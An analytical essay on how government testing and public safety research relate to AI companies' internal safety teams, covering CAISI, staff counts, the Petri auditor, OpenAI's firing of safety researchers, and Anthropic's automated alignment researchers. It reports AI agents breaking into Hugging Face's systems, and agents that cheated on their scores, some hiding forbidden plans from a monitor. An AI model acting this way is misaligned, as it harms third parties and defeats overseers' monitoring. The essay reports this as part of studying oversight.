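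Government testing can also work against a company's safety team. If a government institute tests a model for two weeks and finds no problems, a manager can cite that result to argue for release, even if the safety team has found a problem the institute didn't look for. The safety team would then need the details of the institute's test to show what it left out.

OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press, so it presumably doesn't see government testing as just a nuisance. But the request doesn't show whether government testing adds to OpenAI's own work, since a company that wanted the government to take over some of its testing would ask for the same thing. OpenAI might also hope that voluntary federal tests will make stricter laws less likely.

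### The Hugging Face investigation

In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents on OpenAI's premises in August. Both are nonprofits that depend heavily on philanthropy, not government bodies.

Investigators of such an incident need a record of every step the agent took, as well as access to the model. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can get this right and still make a serious mistake on the way. The company holds the records, and its staff are most likely to know what is missing from them. METR and Redwood could therefore add an independent judgement, but they couldn't replace OpenAI's own team.

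Some would say that a public body should have done this job, since the victim was another company and people outside both companies have an interest in knowing what went wrong. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that leaving companies to police their own models, without a clear role for government, weakens independent checks on them. He wants officials to publicly explain decisions about AI safety. Donors and nonprofits don't answer to voters, and a company can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator.

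The practical case for philanthropy is that it can pay for skilled people when the government doesn't. CAISI lost its director in the month of the attack and has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart. If CAISI alone had been able to investigate, OpenAI's own account might have been the only one. A president also can't dismiss the leaders of METR or Redwood.

However, if philanthropy pays nonprofits to investigate each serious incident, Congress may see less need to pay for a public investigator. The nonprofits would still lack the power to make a company hand over its records or let their investigators in.

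CAISI lacks that power too. Its agreements are voluntary, so it would also have needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the attack. Replacing METR and Redwood with CAISI would therefore have changed who paid for the investigation more than what the investigators could demand.

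## Large and small internal safety teams compared

A fault report from a government tester is of little use to a company that has nobody to reproduce the fault. The same may be true of public research in general. A company with a hundred safety researchers could use it to extend their work, while a company with three could rely on it for work it would otherwise have skipped. This difference would be expected if a firm's ability to use outside research, called its absorptive capacity, grows with the research it does itself. Checking this requires figures for team size, which the leading developers don't publish.

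### How many people work on safety

The broadest recent count appeared in Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the result as 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai defined safety broadly, counting people who work on security or on users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are usually outsiders paid for each fault they find.

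Anthropic had 119 of the 373 people. It replied that this "materially understates" how many of its staff are employed to reduce risks, because safety work is part of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also thought the estimates were too low, but none of the three gave its own number. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, attributes about 200 of the 373 to OpenAI and two or three to xAI, which would leave about 50 at Google DeepMind. This breakdown is second-hand and unconfirmed.

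*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an earlier forum post from September 2025, uses a much narrower definition and estimates how many full-time staff each organisation has for technical safety research. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and guessed the number of staff.

The table combines the two estimates with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists the twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. These frameworks describe how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

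| Company | Technical safety researchers, September 2025 | Safety-related staff, March 2026 | Known safety work | On METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 | Interpretability, automated audits | Yes |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 (unconfirmed) | Language-model safety, monitoring of agents | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | About 50 (by subtraction) | Mixed technical research, including interpretability | Yes |
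| Meta | 5 | – | Language-model safety | Yes |
| xAI | – | 2 or 3 (unconfirmed) | Refusal training, audits of its own models | Yes |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | No |
| Alibaba | – | – | A few published papers | No |

The two estimates disagree about which company has the largest team. Among the three leading companies, OpenAI has the fewest safety staff in the 2025 estimate and the most in the 2026 one, and six months of hiring can't explain the thirteenfold difference between its two figures. Plotting the use of public research against team size could therefore give opposite results depending on the estimate used. A cruder comparison is safer. The three leading companies have several times as many safety staff as Meta in the 2025 estimate, and several times as many as xAI in the 2026 one.

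The gaps for Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba don't mean that these companies have no safety staff. One reader of the 2025 estimate suggested that its compiler look for missing organisations among Chinese research institutes. The compiler also mostly counted people at organisations known for AI safety, and so missed researchers who do similar work under another name.

By the same post's narrow definition, UK AISI, a government body, had the largest team on the list, with 50 technical safety staff, or about 8% of the 620 people counted worldwide. If public hiring leaves companies short of experienced people, small companies that can't match the pay at Anthropic or OpenAI would probably be affected most.

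### One public tool at two companies

UK AISI's testing framework, Inspect, is the best-documented case of a publicly funded method that both a large and a small team have used. Anthropic built its automated auditor, Petri, on Inspect, and xAI later adapted Petri.

Anthropic researchers have since found another use for this software. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran Petri on Inspect to check whether new training methods had made models safer. For each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, they instructed the auditor to invent a new scenario and wrote a scale from 1 to 10 for rating the worst thing the model did in it. In some experiments, the training also had to improve the Petri score, so the measurement software became part of the training system.

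xAI's published use of the software stops at measurement, which fits the idea that a small team can run a finished tool but only a large one has the people to build on it. But these are only two companies, and they differ in much more than the size of their safety teams. They also differ in how much they publish. xAI had no papers in the Future of Life Institute's count, so its engineers could have used the audit results in training without leaving any public trace. For the same reason, it is much harder to follow general knowledge into a small team than a tool. A company that writes no papers cites nobody.

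xAI got Petri from Anthropic, so a small team may also get some of the benefit of public research through a larger competitor that publishes its tools. If public research led the larger team to shrink, the small team could lose something too, even though its own work hadn't changed.

### What internal teams want from outsiders

MATS Research pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, it held 23 interviews to find out what employers needed, speaking with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. One person did all the interviews and wrote up his impressions. MATS chose the organisations itself and doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. It also doesn't separate companies with large safety teams from those with small ones. MATS has an interest in the answers because it trains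 people for these jobs.

The main shortage was of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few people well, so an organisation with money to spare may still be unable to take on beginners. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they trust a recommendation from a researcher they know more than they trust publications or interviews. Public money for doctoral students would do little to relieve this shortage soon unless it also paid for their supervisors.

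Employers also wanted to see candidates at work for longer than the usual three-month fellowship, though some preferred four-week trials so they could screen four or five times as many people. For technical jobs, they wanted candidates with practice in large shared codebases. MATS suggests giving trainees access to computing clusters where they could get this practice. A government could pay for that access without knowing anything about a company's private research plans.

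According to MATS, frontier companies separate safety research from building its results into products. An engineer who trains a model to refuse more harmful requests must avoid making it worse at coding, getting facts right or following ordinary instructions. MATS writes that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". Companies mostly give it to engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. If MATS is right, a company can have excellent safety researchers and still make little use of a public result because it has no engineers free to put it into the product.

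Delaney and colleagues are more optimistic about what outsiders can do. They think universities may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, since developing better techniques doesn't require the largest models and the work produces papers. This is compatible with the MATS finding, which was about products, not research. Chen and colleagues challenge that finding more directly. They studied the conflict between safety and usefulness in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, which a university could train, and rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. So outsiders can study a simplified form of the conflict, though they can't work out the right balance for a commercial model, which has many more requirements that only its developer can see.

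### Teams that lost people

If a company's use of outside research depends on its safety team, that use should change when the team does. OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The company closed the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts eight recent departures among people known for their concern about AI safety, and reports that OpenAI planned to spread the team's work across its other research.

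OpenAI probably lost some of its ability to use outside research. In December 2023 it had announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, which funded work by outside researchers. Ten people had contributed to the announcement, not counting administrators and communications staff, and only three of them were still at the company the following May. Those who left would have been among the best placed to judge the funded projects and explain the results to colleagues.

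Other evidence doesn't show a lasting decline. The Future of Life Institute counted more relevant papers from OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, although some of the 2024 papers must have come from work the old team had already done. OpenAI also later contributed to UK AISI's grants for alignment research. Neither fact shows whether its staff read and used more or less outside research, and a lot else had changed. The board had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and OpenAI was growing quickly.

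Public research is unlikely to have caused the closure, though the dates alone could suggest crowding out. UK AISI was only a few months old, and the people who left gave other reasons. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been short of computing power.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were a tiny share of its safety staff by Glass.ai's broad count, but they had unusually close contact with outsiders. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that METR staff and a Redwood Research employee working for METR had spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was their main technical contact. Balesni was working with other companies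 on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) that an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns.

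Korbak fears that OpenAI will now pull back from METR, and Wang thinks other employees will be afraid to work closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI says it is about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors, so its formal contact with outsiders could grow while informal contact shrinks. Informal contact may matter more for absorbing research, because it lets a company's researcher ask why a method failed before anyone has written up the work. METR is a nonprofit rather than a public body, but staff wary of talking to it would presumably be wary of talking to a government institute too.

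Korbak's career also shows how knowledge can move from a public body to a company. He was at UK AISI, and Balesni at Apollo Research, when they led *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Both later joined OpenAI. In other industries, public research most clearly led companies to do more research of their own by training people. But their arrival is hard to credit with a change at OpenAI, because the company describes this kind of monitoring as a long-standing part of its research, and companies usually hire people for work they have already decided to do.

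UK AISI loses a researcher in such a move, and the company loses the expertise too if it later dismisses that person. Others can still use the research that person has published. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. Six months later, one of the tests Chen and colleagues used came from his 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong.

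### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues asked whether AI agents could do part of a safety team's job. They built agents from Claude Opus 4.8, which they call automated alignment researchers, and gave them ten alignment failures to reduce, including sycophancy, deception, leaks of private information and compliance with jailbreaks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that people are the bottleneck in alignment research because there are many more promising directions than researchers to follow them.

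For each failure, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper explaining it. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program tested it on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions.

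The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its overall score is 40%, compared with 57% using an ordinary average. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

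The agents improved the score for all ten failures and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top-ranked methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the researchers had kept from the agents. Selected methods did better in nearly all the Petri audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In the process, the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The capability check was loose, since a method generally failed it only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that a model is as capable as before. A company with paying customers would probably want to fix a ten-point loss before releasing the model, which is the kind of work MATS describes.

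### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, two and a half on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

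The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The people couldn't run an experiment, see what went wrong and try again, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. The highest of 150 noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. Under the scoring rule, a human idea that worked on all but one benchmark could also score zero, and its author had no chance to fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

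In Anthropic's summary, the size of the agents' advantage depends on which figures are compared. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents' figure averages the winning method from each run, while the human figure averages single attempts. When Anthropic compares the agents' best method with the best human proposal, it puts the agents' advantage at only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the study as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at frontier companies might do better with more time and stronger incentives.

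The agents' lower cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run and each researcher was paid $150 an hour, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. These figures leave out the computing power for training and the time people spent choosing and checking the benchmarks.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its version closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was working on, while Anthropic's full training must address many others. The result therefore doesn't show that 60 hours of automated work could replace most of what the company's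 alignment staff do.

The agents also needed supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that later models may not.

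### Absorbing outside research or replacing it

These agents are good at using outside research. The survey they worked from gives instructions for each published method, including the settings needed to reproduce it. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a sycophancy test, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be partly chance, but it suggests that published research still matters to a company with automated researchers. It may even matter more, because agents can test an idea in an afternoon that a busy team might never have tried.

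Chen and colleagues gave 30 agent runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both had read the same literature, so the result shows only that one more suggestion added little, not that human ideas are worthless. Public grants for another way to train a well-studied failure out of models are therefore increasingly likely to fund work that a company could do cheaply itself.

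The agents still need benchmarks, because they can't work on a failure that nobody can measure. When they had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise, so each failure needs several good tests. Some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, and others may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that people already understand fairly well, though the version on Anthropic's blog had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Public money for new tests, or for problems where people can't easily judge the answer, would give such agents something to work on instead of competing with them.

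Automated researchers also make headcount a poorer measure of a company's safety effort. A team of 50 with a large share of the company's computing power could now run more experiments than a team of 200 without it. Headcount was never very reliable. Olson points out that about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's prize-winning work on protein folding, and that one person was the main author of the long document setting out Claude's values. Headcount can also overstate safety effort. If a company moved 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, a broad count of its safety staff would jump, even if none of them worked on alignment. Outsiders would learn more from the computing power a company gives to safety work and the number of experienced people who check the results, but companies don't publish those figures either.

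Anthropic has publicly released the software behind its automated researchers. A company with three safety staff could in principle run hundreds of experiments with it, which might narrow the gap between small and large teams. But somebody has to choose the benchmarks, read samples of the model's answers to check that each test measures the right thing, and decide whether a ten-point loss in another ability is acceptable. The employers MATS interviewed said senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing. If the same is true of safety research, the companies with the most experienced teams will gain the most from the software.
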